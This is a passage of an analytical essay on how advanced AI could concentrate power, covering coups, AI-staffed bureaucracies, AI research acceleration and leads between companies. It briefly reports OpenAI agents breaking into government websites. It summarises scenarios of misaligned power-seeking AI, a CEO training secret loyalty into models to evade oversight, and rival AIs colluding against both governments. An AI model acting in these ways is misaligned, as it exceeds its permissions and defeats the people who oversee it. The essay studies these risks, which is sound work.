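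The Constitutional Court found that the Assembly could vote so quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly. The court removed Yoon from office in April 2025. In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection, as Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026) reports.

The effect of any single refusal is hard to judge. Soldiers had 82 minutes at the Assembly before the vote, and without Kim's delay they would have had about two hours. But the soldiers who arrived tried to avoid violence, so they might have held back for two hours as well. Some refusals achieved less. All seven members of the legal office at a military intelligence command objected to a search of the election commission's servers, but soldiers entered the commission's headquarters, took staff members' phones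 and filmed the computer systems.

### Guessing which side will win

Refusing is dangerous for an officer who doesn't know what the others will do. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, drawing on 300 hours of interviews with participants. Singh treats a coup as a coordination game in which each officer mainly wants to be on the side the other officers choose. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that during a coup it is hard to tell whether it is succeeding and very dangerous to pick the wrong side.

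Coup plotters try to convince officers that most of the army has already joined them. According to a review in Australian Outlook, Singh calls this "making a fact". High-ranking plotters succeed more often, presumably because other officers find them easier to believe.

Suppose an officer rates ending up on the losing side as a harm of 10, and joining a coup the officer disapproves of as a further harm of 2. The officer will still join if the coup seems more than 60 per cent likely to succeed. An officer who approves of the coup just as strongly will join if it seems more than 40 per cent likely to succeed. Their opinions of the coup therefore affect what they do only when its chance of success seems to be between 40 and 60 per cent.

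On this account, the check is less reliable than it appeared that night in Seoul. Officers who disapprove of a coup may still carry it out if each believes the others will obey. They are more likely to refuse when they can all see the same sign that the coup is failing, as South Korea's officers could after the vote at 01:02.

### Soldiers who cannot refuse

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could remove this check. Even dictators now need soldiers, civil servants and a large workforce, which spreads power through society. If AI systems did all that work and were loyal to one leader, the leader would not need anyone else's cooperation. Strikes and civil disobedience might then fail because AI could do the strikers' jobs. The leader's allies could lose their influence too. In Myerson's account, rulers accept a court or council to recruit supporters,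 so a ruler who could replace supporters with AI would no longer have that reason to accept one.

This forecast concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategic planning. No country has an army of this kind. Davidson and colleagues expect armed forces to be cautious about fully autonomous systems, but they think competition could push them to rush adoption without adequate safeguards. They also warn that a system's loyalty to one person could be hard to detect, so a country might lose this check on its rulers without knowing it.

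Loyalty to one leader is a design choice, however, and developers could instead train AI to refuse unlawful orders. Such a system might refuse more reliably than human officers, because if every copy would refuse the same order, none would have to guess what the others would do. But the same uniformity makes a bad design more dangerous, since copies of one model would probably all obey or all refuse. In South Korea, by contrast, the Army's 1st Corps sent no troops after its legal director called the order illegal, while other corps did send them.

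If an automated system in Kim's place had checked only that the request came from an authorised commander, it would have let the helicopters through at 22:46. If it had also required a clear purpose, it would have refused, as Kim did. Intimidation by a superior would not have affected it, but whoever operated it could have changed the rule.

### The president and the civil service

Officials can limit a leader without openly refusing anything. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2025) argues that the real limit on American presidents has always been practical rather than constitutional. A president has time to form a view on perhaps 20 or 30 major issues, while nearly 3 million employees make decisions on everything else. They may delay an instruction, misread it or never hear of it. Harry Truman predicted that nothing would happen when Dwight Eisenhower,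 a former general, sat in the Oval Office saying "Do this! Do that!"

AI could remove that limit. A model trained on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts could check every government memo against what the president would probably want. It could also supply a presidential "opinion" on issues the president had never considered, such as organic food labels or wetland permits. LawAI's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* describes a president commanding a coordinated "swarm" of obedient AI agents instead of overseeing a fragmented bureaucracy.

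Rozenshtein also expects AI to expand what presidents can do with the powers they already have. They could claim emergency powers more often because AI helps foreign attackers, flood the public with personalised messages, and conduct secret military operations too fast for Congress to follow. They could also enforce every law completely. Congress set many penalties assuming that officials would overlook most minor violations. If a fine is $500 and officials catch one violation in 50, a violation costs the offender $10 on average. If an AI system caught every violation, each would cost $500, even though Congress had not changed the law.

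Only a small part of this has happened. In early 2025 the Trump administration emailed federal employees, asking them either to return to the office, pledge loyalty and accept downsizing, or to resign. The Department of Government Efficiency used Meta's Llama 2 model to classify the replies. It later asked employees to list what they had done that week, and used AI to judge whether their work was essential. Rozenshtein points out that the same technology could assess loyalty or dissent, but does not report that anyone has used it this way.

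The rest of the argument is a forecast, but it does not depend on AI that matches humans at most tasks. Rozenshtein thought that existing tools, or those of the next few years, would be enough. If anything, he has so far underestimated how fast AI would improve. He expected it to produce advanced mathematical proofs by 2030 at the latest, and it was doing so by late 2026.

A president who replaces officials with AI may come to depend on the company that supplies it. Anthropic could hold out against the Department of War partly because officials still wanted its product. But anyone can download and run Llama, so Meta could not have withheld it from the government. A supplier is therefore a much weaker check on a government that can run a good enough model by itself.

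Voters may also reasonably want officials to do what an elected president asks. A civil servant who quietly delays a lawful policy is using power that nobody voted to give them. Rozenshtein accepts that AI could make government faster, more accurate and less biased, but thinks that professional independence and expert dissent may protect the country from tyranny. That argument is strongest when officials resist unlawful orders. Delaying lawful ones is harder to defend, because it could equally hinder a president who was trying to undo a predecessor's abuses.

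Human officials do not guarantee a check either. V-Dem's score for legislative constraints on the American president fell more in 2025 than in any earlier year, even though people still held every seat in Congress. AI could also make some abuses easier to prove. Yoon gave some of his orders by telephone, whereas instructions to an AI system could leave a written record, if the government has to keep it and a court can demand it. DiNapoli (2026), responding to Rozenshtein, considers how an AI model centred on the Oval Office could change official records as well as decisions.

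### What oil states show about taxes

Rentier states live mainly on income such as oil revenue rather than on taxes from their citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment* uses them as a precedent for states that would live on AI profits. People who pay little tax have less reason to take part in politics, and the government can use its income to keep the army and social elites loyal. The paper gives South Korea and Taiwan as opposite examples. Their authoritarian governments needed educated workers, and their investment in schooling helped bring about democracy roughly two generations later.

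The political scientist Michael Ross tested the idea in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), with data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. States that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after Ross allowed for income and several other factors. He suggested that oil money reduces the demand for accountability by allowing low taxes and generous spending, that it pays for stronger security forces, and that it does not bring the education and specialised jobs that help people organise.

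Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that comparing different countries can mislead, since a country may have been autocratic long before anyone found oil there. They instead followed each country over time, in some cases from the 19th century, to see whether it became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. They found no such pattern over the long run. If anything, countries became more democratic as their reliance grew.

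Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that analysing the long period as a whole hid a turning point. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then took control of the industry and received far more of the money. Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data, letting the effect of oil differ between the two periods, and found that oil made transitions to democracy less likely in the later one.

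Their reply is persuasive because the theory concerns the income a government receives, and a government still depends on its taxpayers if its oil profits go abroad. But the reply mainly shows that oil helps autocracies last, not that it destroys democracies. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Established laws and elections can evidently survive a large income that does not come from citizens' work, and a democracy that began to live on AI profits would start from a similar position.

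In another respect, the oil-state comparison may understate the danger. Oil states' rulers still need people to serve as soldiers, police and officials, and AI might replace all of them. The effect also depends on where AI profits go. If foreign AI takes citizens' jobs, their government may get neither the taxes those workers paid nor the AI profits. A government funded by taxes on a few AI companies at home would depend on those companies instead of on its citizens.

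### How the loss could spread

*Gradual Disempowerment* combines these changes to argue that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system trying to seize power, because companies and governments would have ordinary reasons to replace people with AI.

The argument starts with the economy, where companies have reasons to replace people with AI. They can copy an AI system cheaply and run it day and night, without paying a minimum wage or social security contributions. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose business to one that doesn't. People may also stop training for jobs that they expect AI to take, which makes replacing them even easier.

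Workers whom AI replaces lose leverage as well as wages. A strike does little harm to an employer that can use AI instead, and a boycott is weak if the customers have little to spend. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar calls labour a valuable good that nobody can seize. A government can lock up workers but cannot take their ability to work and use it without them. LawAI argues that control of data centres and models is easier to centralise than control of human skills, which are today's largest source of wealth.

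Culture has also depended on people, because an ideology that ruins the communities that adopt it tends to die out with them. If AI systems could write, spread and respond to ideas by themselves, a harmful ideology could survive without human followers. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives "Sydney", a volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, as an early and mostly harmless example. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became part of other models' training data, and some of those models now readily imitate it.

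The paper argues that influence among the economy, the state and public opinion can harm people as well as protect them. The state could support people whom the economy no longer needs, and public opinion could restrain the state, but tobacco companies used their wealth to shape both laws and attitudes for decades. Even when the state does support people, they can become dependent on it. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. Citizens then depend on the state for what they need, while the state no longer depends on their work, so by Emerson's rule it has gained power over them.

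The paper distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have little influence over what the economy produces or what the government does. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, food or energy because AI systems outbid them.

| Step | Observed so far | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | AI does some tasks in companies and government | AI does nearly all work better or more cheaply than people |
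| Loss of leverage | Oil income made democratic transitions less likely after the 1970s, though scholars dispute this | Strikes, boycotts and refusals stop working |
| Culture | AI companions, AI-written content, "Sydney" | Ideas spread and survive without people |
| State | AI sorted federal employees' replies in 2025 | AI replaces most officials and soldiers |
| Spillover | Companies have used wealth to change laws and opinion | Losses in each area prevent people from repairing the others |

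Most of the argument is a forecast. According to figures cited in *Gradual Disempowerment*, labour's share of American national income has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. Hadshar says that if AI stopped improving, power would become only moderately concentrated, within the historical range.

But steady incomes would not prove that workers' leverage was safe. In a simple model in the paper, wages rise while AI takes over the early tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. A better indicator would be whether employers and governments can keep operating when workers strike.

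### Resistance and uneven adoption

People might see what was happening and try to stop it long before wages collapsed. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for depicting a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Every feedback loop in these scenarios makes matters worse, whereas historically new technologies have also provoked conflicts that changed how people used them. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

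Jedlička thinks the expectation of powerful AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives, just as a rumour that a bank is about to fail can make even a sound bank fail by leading customers to withdraw their money. Acting on that expectation could help workers, who have the most leverage while employers still need them. A union could strike now for legal guarantees that it would be unable to win later.

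*Gradual Disempowerment* considers resistance, but predicts that those who resist will lose out to those who do not. A country that limited AI to protect its citizens' influence might fall behind one that did not, and the states whose people had the least say could end up with the most powerful economies. This reasoning is strongest for companies in a competitive market. A state with a large economy and secure borders can accept slower growth for decades, and many already do when they protect farmers or restrict working hours.

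Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds and in different ways under different political systems. Uneven adoption gives some countries time to learn from others' mistakes, but within a country it could make resistance harder. If AI replaces translators this year and accountants three years later, the accountants may enjoy cheap translation until then and see little reason to strike in support of the translators. The order in which jobs disappear could therefore divide citizens without anyone planning it, whereas the leader in Weingast's game divides them on purpose.

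Jedlička relies on social theory and historical analogies, not on measurements of how people are responding to AI. The theory and analogies give good reason to doubt that disempowerment would go smoothly, but they cannot show that the people resisting it would win.

### AI for those who check power

AI can also strengthen the people and organisations that keep others in check. As an example of what AI can do, Rozenshtein cites FINRA, the American financial industry's self-regulatory body, which already uses algorithms to monitor 600 billion transactions a day, far more than human analysts could examine. An auditor could have AI read every contract a ministry signs instead of a small sample, and a journalist could search a million leaked documents for the few that matter. A court could use it to clear a backlog and rule before the damage is done.

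*Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that citizens could have AI delegates represent their interests, since people alone may be too slow to keep up with institutions run by AI. A delegate could read a proposed law, work out how it would affect the person it represents, and object before the deadline. This would help most with matters that citizens now ignore because each has too little at stake to spend time reading about them.

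In Bovens's terms, such tools help with information and debate but much less with consequences. A delegate can show that an official broke the law but cannot make the official obey. Somebody still has to enforce the court's order, withhold the money or refuse to carry out the instruction. If AI has replaced the people who could do those things, citizens may know more precisely what officials are doing but no longer be able to stop it.

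The benefit also depends on who supplies the tools. A citizen's AI delegate may run on a model from the company the citizen wants to challenge, and a newspaper may rent its AI from a firm it is investigating. Governments and large companies can usually afford more computing power than the courts, auditors and journalists who watch them. If both sides get better AI but the stronger side gets much more of it, the checks on that side could still weaken.

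## When one actor's AI outweighs everyone else's

Courts, journalists and rival companies could all have AI that is excellent by today's standards and still be unable to restrain an actor whose AI was far better. In the usual account of how one actor could reach that position, AI speeds up AI research, which turns a lead of a few months into a large gap in capability. The leader keeps its best systems to itself and uses them to gain more economic, military or political strength than everyone else combined.

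In the first link, AI systems build better AI systems, which build the next ones even faster. If this goes far enough, many writers call it an intelligence explosion. They expect it to end in superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all mental work.

### What a three-month lead is worth

The leading companies have been within a few months of one another for about two years, according to Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?* Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, argues that the same few months would mean much more if progress became very fast. If capability doubles every *D* months, an actor that is *L* months ahead has

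2^(*L*/*D*)

times its rival's capability. The table gives this factor for three leads.

| Capability doubles every | One-month lead | Three-month lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.06 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 month | 2 | 8 | 64 |

Capability here means how much useful work a system can do on a given set of computers. No existing test measures this directly, so the table shows how a lead grows with the speed of progress but doesn't show how large any real lead is.

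Suppose two companies both double their capability every year, and one is three months behind. The leader's AI then takes over its research, and its capability starts doubling every month. The rival reaches the same point three months later and speeds up too, but by then the leader is eight times as capable, and it stays that far ahead as long as both keep doubling monthly. If the leader hits a limit six months after it speeds up, the rival hits the same limit three months later and the lead is gone. In this example, the leader has more than twice its rival's capability for about seven months. To stay ahead, it would have to use that time to slow the rival down or to gain an advantage that lasts after the rival's capability catches up.

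In the models of alliances, an actor can dominate once it outweighs all its rivals combined. An actor eight times ahead of each rival may not reach that threshold. A leader with 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power, about the most that OpenAI had in use at the end of 2025, would need to get about 5.7 times as much out of each chip as everyone else to match the remaining 85 per cent. For a three-month lead to provide that advantage, the leader's capability would have to double about every five weeks. This calculation treats the rest of the world as a single opponent, but alliances against a leader often fail, so a smaller lead might be enough.

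### Depending on a company's AI for protection against it

Cotra thinks people will need AI to stop others who misuse it, just as the police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Developers already use AI to find and patch software flaws before attackers can exploit them. Auditors may need it to catch fraud that is too fast and subtle for people to follow, and police forces may need it to stop intelligent drones. These defences work if the defenders can get AI about as good as the attackers'.

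If one company is far ahead, nobody else can supply AI as good as its own. In Cotra's example, the public might then have to rely on Claude for protection against Claude. The state would also depend on the company, and by Emerson's rule that dependence would give the company enormous power over it. In 2026, by contrast, the Department of War could threaten to drop Anthropic because other suppliers had comparable models.

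Cotra describes two ways the company could use its position. It could train its AI to be loyal to the company or its chief executive and then sell it to the police and the armed forces, which would fill the government with double agents. Or it could sell nothing and put its best AI to work internally, perhaps on weapons that could threaten the American military. An outside party would need to verify that companies complied with Cotra's proposed remedies, which concern access to models and the models' loyalty.

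The argument is strongest for threats that a defender can meet only with equally good AI, such as a stream of new attacks on software that has to stay online. Some defences don't depend on matching the attacker's AI. An election authority can count paper ballots by hand, and an army can keep some weapons off networks. A government that moved everything to AI would give up these defences, so its vulnerability would depend on its own choices as well as the size of the company's lead.

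### How much AI speeds up AI research

The best evidence on the first link comes from a single company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research (summarised in Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Over 11 weeks, a small team reviewed test results for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staff, and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees.

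METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the tests, and it falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and it tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to help from AI. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent messier work.

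If capability used to double every year, a three-month lead made one actor's AI about 1.2 times as capable as its rival's. With progress 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast, the same lead would make it 1.2 to 1.7 times as capable. Progress would have to be twelve times as fast for that lead to make it eight times as capable. AI does seem to be speeding up AI research, but on these figures it has not yet turned a lead of a few months into a large gap.

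The dispute over an intelligence explosion is about whether the acceleration will compound. Suppose the next doubling of capability takes six months and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The doublings then take 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months, and any number of them fits within a year. This requires AI to speed up research by more than the research gets harder. If the difficulty grows faster instead, and each doubling takes 10 per cent longer than the last, three doublings starting from six months take almost 20 months, and a lead of a fixed number of months becomes a slightly smaller lead in capability each time.

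Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, draws a similar conclusion but allows that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against a sudden stop, but it doesn't show that each doubling will be faster than the last. One doubling of the pace, measured at one company with wide uncertainty, is consistent with both cases above.

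Outsiders can't examine the evidence closely because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. According to METR, the company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable aim for a business, and if the information would help rivals, withholding it preserves Anthropic's lead. But the redactions also leave the public dependent on METR's summary. A government that wanted to know whether an intelligence explosion had begun would need better access than the public has.

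Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", and Anthropic itself decides when it has met it. The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In the filing for its share offering, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who did not work on the METR report, reads the report as evidence that Anthropic has already met it.

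### How far ahead the leaders are

In November 2026 no developer had a large lead among released models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and trailed it by three points on another index. When two competitors are this close, each can supply customers the other cuts off, and neither can easily dictate terms to a government.

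Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are another check because no company can withdraw them. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open models had been an average of four months, or eight points on its index, behind the best closed models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. If progress became twice as fast and open models stayed four months behind, the gap would double to 16 points.

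The gap is probably larger in some of the skills that matter most for power. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the leading open model six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. Britain's AI safety institute had estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). A defender six months behind would face an attacker with 1.4 times its capability if capability doubled once a year, and 64 times if it doubled monthly.

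Public tests can make a trailing developer look closer to the leader than it is, since developers can tune their models to do well on them. An older comparison, *How far behind are open models*, used 17 tests and found open models four to six months behind on the public ones but eight to ten months behind on those with secret questions. A developer can also choose which results to publish. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its open model Kimi-K3 in July 2026, it released scores on 35 tests. The model beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them but the stronger Claude Fable 5 on only 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Kimi-K3 also did well on an outside measure, ranking third on an index compiled by an independent tester.

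All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. A company may be using a model internally that is months ahead of anything on sale, and so may its rivals. So far commercial pressure has worked against secrecy, because a company that keeps its best model to itself gives up the sales revenue. That pressure would weaken if using the model for research were worth more to the company than selling it.

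Computing power also affects the gap. James Tillman, writing in *ForeWord*, the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation that studies rapid AI progress, describes models that keep improving as they spend more computing power on a task, far beyond what they spent on any one task in training. Developers seem to have started to achieve this only in the past year, and perhaps only in some fields. Where it works, a company with a huge data centre can get much more from a model than a newspaper can from an identical copy. Such scaling also makes dangerous abilities harder to rule out, because a tester with a modest budget might miss what the model could do with 10,000 times as much computing power. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder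 to measure.

### From capability to power

A company with the best AI would still have to turn it into money, weapons or political influence. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), imagines what such a company might have to work with, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" of millions of copies of a model that work at 10 to 100 times human speed. In three months, each copy could do between two and a half and 25 years of human work. But Amodei adds that they may be limited by how quickly the physical world responds. Even if they could design a factory in an afternoon, people or robots would still have to build it.

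Wealth would probably take longer to concentrate than capability. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that no company earns as much as 1 per cent of the world's income, and no country earns more than a quarter. A company that did earn 1 per cent would have to grow 99-fold to match everyone else, even if the rest of the economy stood still. If its income doubled every year, that would take more than six years. Governments would have time to tax it or break it up, unless it had gained control over them by then.

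The leader also depends on others for chips and electricity, but these checks work at different speeds. Almost every developer buys chips designed by Nvidia or made by TSMC. If these companies stopped deliveries, the developer could not expand, but its existing chips would keep running for years. Within a seven-month window, an embargo might come too late. A power cut works at once. A government that can order one, or send police into a data centre, has a strong check on any company whose computers are on its territory. The company could weaken that check by spreading its computers across several countries or generating its own electricity.

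Nuclear weapons are a serious obstacle to a state that wants to use AI to dominate others. If a defence stopped 95 per cent of a rival's 200 warheads, ten would still land. The state with the stronger AI would need a nearly perfect defence or a way to destroy the warheads before launch, and the rival would have to believe that it worked. Superhuman AI might find a way to do either, but software alone would not be enough, and large weapons programmes are hard to hide.

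In a November 2026 podcast episode described in Forethought's *ForeWord*, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss whether SpaceX's Starship rocket could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity, and whether American missile interceptors in orbit could then undermine nuclear deterrence. Rivals might respond with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers or strikes on launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but hold back from using it. If so, nuclear deterrence would last only as long as American leaders chose restraint, and other countries would be dominated in Pettit's sense, as slaves are even when their master is mild-tempered.

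Nuclear deterrence also protects states only from one another. It would not stop a president or a chief executive from using AI to take over their own country, and it would make foreign intervention riskier. Davidson and colleagues think someone who wanted to dominate the world might do best to start with a coup in the country that leads in AI.

### Who would be most likely to take control

nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, which Forethought's newsletter published in late November, puts numbers on the possible routes. The pseudonymous author estimates a chance of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people in control of them intend.

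Most of the risk involves a head of government. In the two largest routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or a democratic leader teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the head of a company add up to about 8 per cent. In nonplus's view, these are less likely mainly because a government can notice and stop a company on its territory that is becoming too strong.

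These figures are almost entirely judgement. The author combined overall gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs were more detailed gut estimates, and the ranges are wide. Breaking a question into parts can expose mistakes, but the inputs are still guesses. Small changes in those guesses can also change the result a lot. If a route has five steps and each is 75 per cent likely once the previous one has happened, the whole route has a chance of about 24 per cent. A reader who put every step ten points lower would get 12 per cent, about half the risk, and one who put every step ten points higher would get 44 per cent, almost double.

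This estimate also depends on its two assumptions. Someone who thought there was an even chance that both would hold would get a risk of about 12 per cent, and would then have to add the risk in worlds where alignment fails or where people concentrate power without superintelligence.

The ranking of the routes deserves more confidence than the percentages because it rests on a testable argument. The American government has the means to stop a company. In June 2026 it took Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market with a single order. It is less clear whether the government would notice the danger in time. Even OpenAI did not notice when its agents broke into government websites. A developer can still use a model internally after being ordered to stop selling it, and the White House Accord does not require reports to any public authority.

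A company leader could also try to undermine the government from within. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025) describes a scenario in which a chief executive uses unmonitored AI assistants to evade the company's security and train secret loyalty into each new generation of models. After their release, the models help the executive manipulate public debate and neutralise competitors through mergers that the government requires. The government still has the police and army it would need to arrest the executive, but its own advisers now work for the executive. The scenario requires that nobody inspects the training closely enough to notice the secret loyalty, so regular outside audits of training would make it much less plausible.

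A government that keeps its strength can protect the public from the company, but not from the government itself. An official who takes over a company to prevent an abuse of power also gains control of its AI. Linch, a commenter on Cotra's essay, thought partial or full nationalisation much more likely than a company overpowering the state, and worried that the executive branch could then decide the AI's goals. This supports the estimate that a leader working with a company is a greater danger than a company alone. It also fits the coalition model in which a government and a company do better as partners than as rivals.

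Partners in an AI project might not stay equal. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, the American government merges all AI development into one project under a council of officials and executives. The leading company gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president proposes to block the company's merger with a competitor, the council's economic models predict disaster and the proposal fails. The officials can no longer judge independently whether to restrain the company, even though nobody has staged a coup.

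The route through an autocracy fits current conditions less well. Chinese open models are months behind, and Rhodium Group estimates that in 2030 the United States would have at least three times as much AI computing power as Chinese firms could use. To take the lead, China would probably need American progress to stall, or factories and power supply to matter more than the best models. The podcast on space considers one such case, in which China pulls ahead during an "industrial explosion", when AI and robots make industry grow extremely fast.

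Other definitions of the danger would give different numbers. Stead and Hobbs ask whether AI lets a small group severely disempower most people in a way that becomes structurally entrenched. A ruling party with thousands of members could meet that definition, but not the one that requires fewer than 25 people to control the future. A short-lived coup would not meet either definition.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

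States that expect to fall behind in AI might not wait to see what the leader does. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence based on this, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because both would be destroyed. The paper argues that AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage, through anything from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres, and that the great powers already deter each other in this way. It also recommends that states keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors and strengthen their own economies and armed forces.

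*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes the threat of sabotage as one of several possible futures, and possibly the default. In this scenario, a state might start with cyberattacks, escalate to corrupting a rival's models, and in the extreme destroy data centres or the chip factories that supply them. It might do so because it fears the rival, or because it worries that the rival will lose control of its own AI. States could also police themselves to avoid provoking an attack.

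One strength of the proposal is that even a short delay matters in an intelligence explosion. If capability doubles every month, an attack that delays the leader by three months wipes out an eightfold lead. The saboteur does not have to match the leader's AI or destroy it permanently.

A state that would attack a rival's AI project to prevent its dominance has to know when to act. An AI breakthrough can be harder to detect than a missile launch, which is visible from space, because it may consist of new software on existing computers. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic with the company's cooperation and could conclude only that progress was between slightly faster and almost three times as fast. A foreign intelligence service would probably know less. It would also have to decide what counts as an aggressive bid for dominance, because a project that could give one state control of the world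 may look much like a company building its next product.

Suppose a state is deciding whether to attack a rival's AI project. It rates domination by the rival as a loss of 100, and the conflict that a successful attack would provoke as a loss of 15. It does better to attack whenever it thinks the chance of domination is above 15 per cent, so it would attack even a project that was 80 per cent likely to be harmless. If the conflict might turn nuclear and the state rates it as a loss of 90, it should attack only when it is more than 90 per cent sure that the project would lead to domination. A state with little to lose by attacking will therefore attack many harmless projects, while a state's threat to attack is hard to believe when attacking is dangerous.

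The leader's progress would also weaken the threat of sabotage. AI that finds and fixes software flaws makes cyberattacks harder, leaving rivals with physical strikes, which carry the greatest risk of war. Rivals might then feel they must attack early or not at all. In the Intelligence Rising games, losing blocs often used force just before the winner could deploy its system. Sabotage may work better as a reason to negotiate limits and inspections than as a substitute for them.

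### Misaligned AI as the dominant actor

The actor that outweighs everyone else could be an AI system with goals its developers did not intend. Davidson and colleagues describe this danger and the danger of an AI-enabled coup in the same three steps. First, people develop superhuman AI. Second, the AI is either misaligned and power-seeking or controlled by a small group. Third, it seizes power for itself or for that group. The same calculations about the size of a lead apply to both dangers, as do the same physical obstacles.

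A misaligned system would start in a weaker position than a president or chief executive, because it would have no legal authority and its computers would belong to someone else. It would have to avoid detection, gain access to resources and survive attempts to shut it down. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step is not evidence for the rest. For example, even if a system is proven able to cause serious disruption, people might still stop it or recover. They compare AI's capability with society's capacity to control it, and warn that neither has an agreed measure. The gap between the two could even widen without control failing, if the safeguards had a large enough margin to begin with.

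By that standard, the intrusions by OpenAI's agents in 2026 are evidence only for the early steps. Nothing in the reports suggests that the agents could have resisted a shutdown or were trying to take control of anything.

Rival AI systems might also fail to check one another. Developers train their systems in broadly similar ways, so Cotra thinks the AI systems running the American and Chinese armed forces could both be misaligned. The two could then cooperate against both governments, even if their goals differed. Each government would have seen the other's AI as the main threat and relied on its own for defence.

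## Proposals for keeping power checked

A government that relies on AI for its defence needs to know whom the AI obeys, and it needs a backup system in case the AI obeys the wrong person. Some proposals would give outsiders information about what AI developers are doing, or give more people access to the best models. Others would let a human or an AI refuse a dangerous order, or divide authority so that no one holds all of it.

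| Proposal | Who would enforce it | Whom it would restrain | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Accredited auditors, with a public body over them | AI developers | Voluntary reviews so far; Illinois requires audits from 2028 |
| Protection and petition rights for staff | Courts or an outside board | Managers of AI developers | California protects some whistleblowers; petition rights are on paper |
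| Sale of models that companies use internally | A regulator with inspectors | The leading developer | On paper |
| Publicly owned AI | The legislature that funds it | AI companies | No public model among the leaders |
| AI that obeys the law | Government buyers, regulators and courts | Officials and company heads | Simulations, with mixed results |
| Approval by an outside board | A contract the company cannot change alone | AI developers | On paper for AI releases |
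| Central oversight with local vetoes and expiry dates | Legislatures, communities and courts | States, companies and AI systems | On paper as a combined scheme |
| Separate bodies to write rules, run systems and judge results | Regulators and organisations that use AI | Whoever runs the system | On paper |
| AI from several suppliers | Government buyers | AI suppliers | In use at the Department of War |

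Most of these proposals are formal checks. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* distinguishes formal checks, such as laws and elections, from hard power, such as money and armed force, and soft checks, such as access to information. It argues that losing one makes the others easier to erode. An auditor's right to enter a data centre, for example, has little effect if nobody can enforce it or tell the public that the auditor was refused entry. That is a reason to set up formal checks early, while governments, rival companies and the press are still strong enough to support them.

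### Finding out what developers are doing

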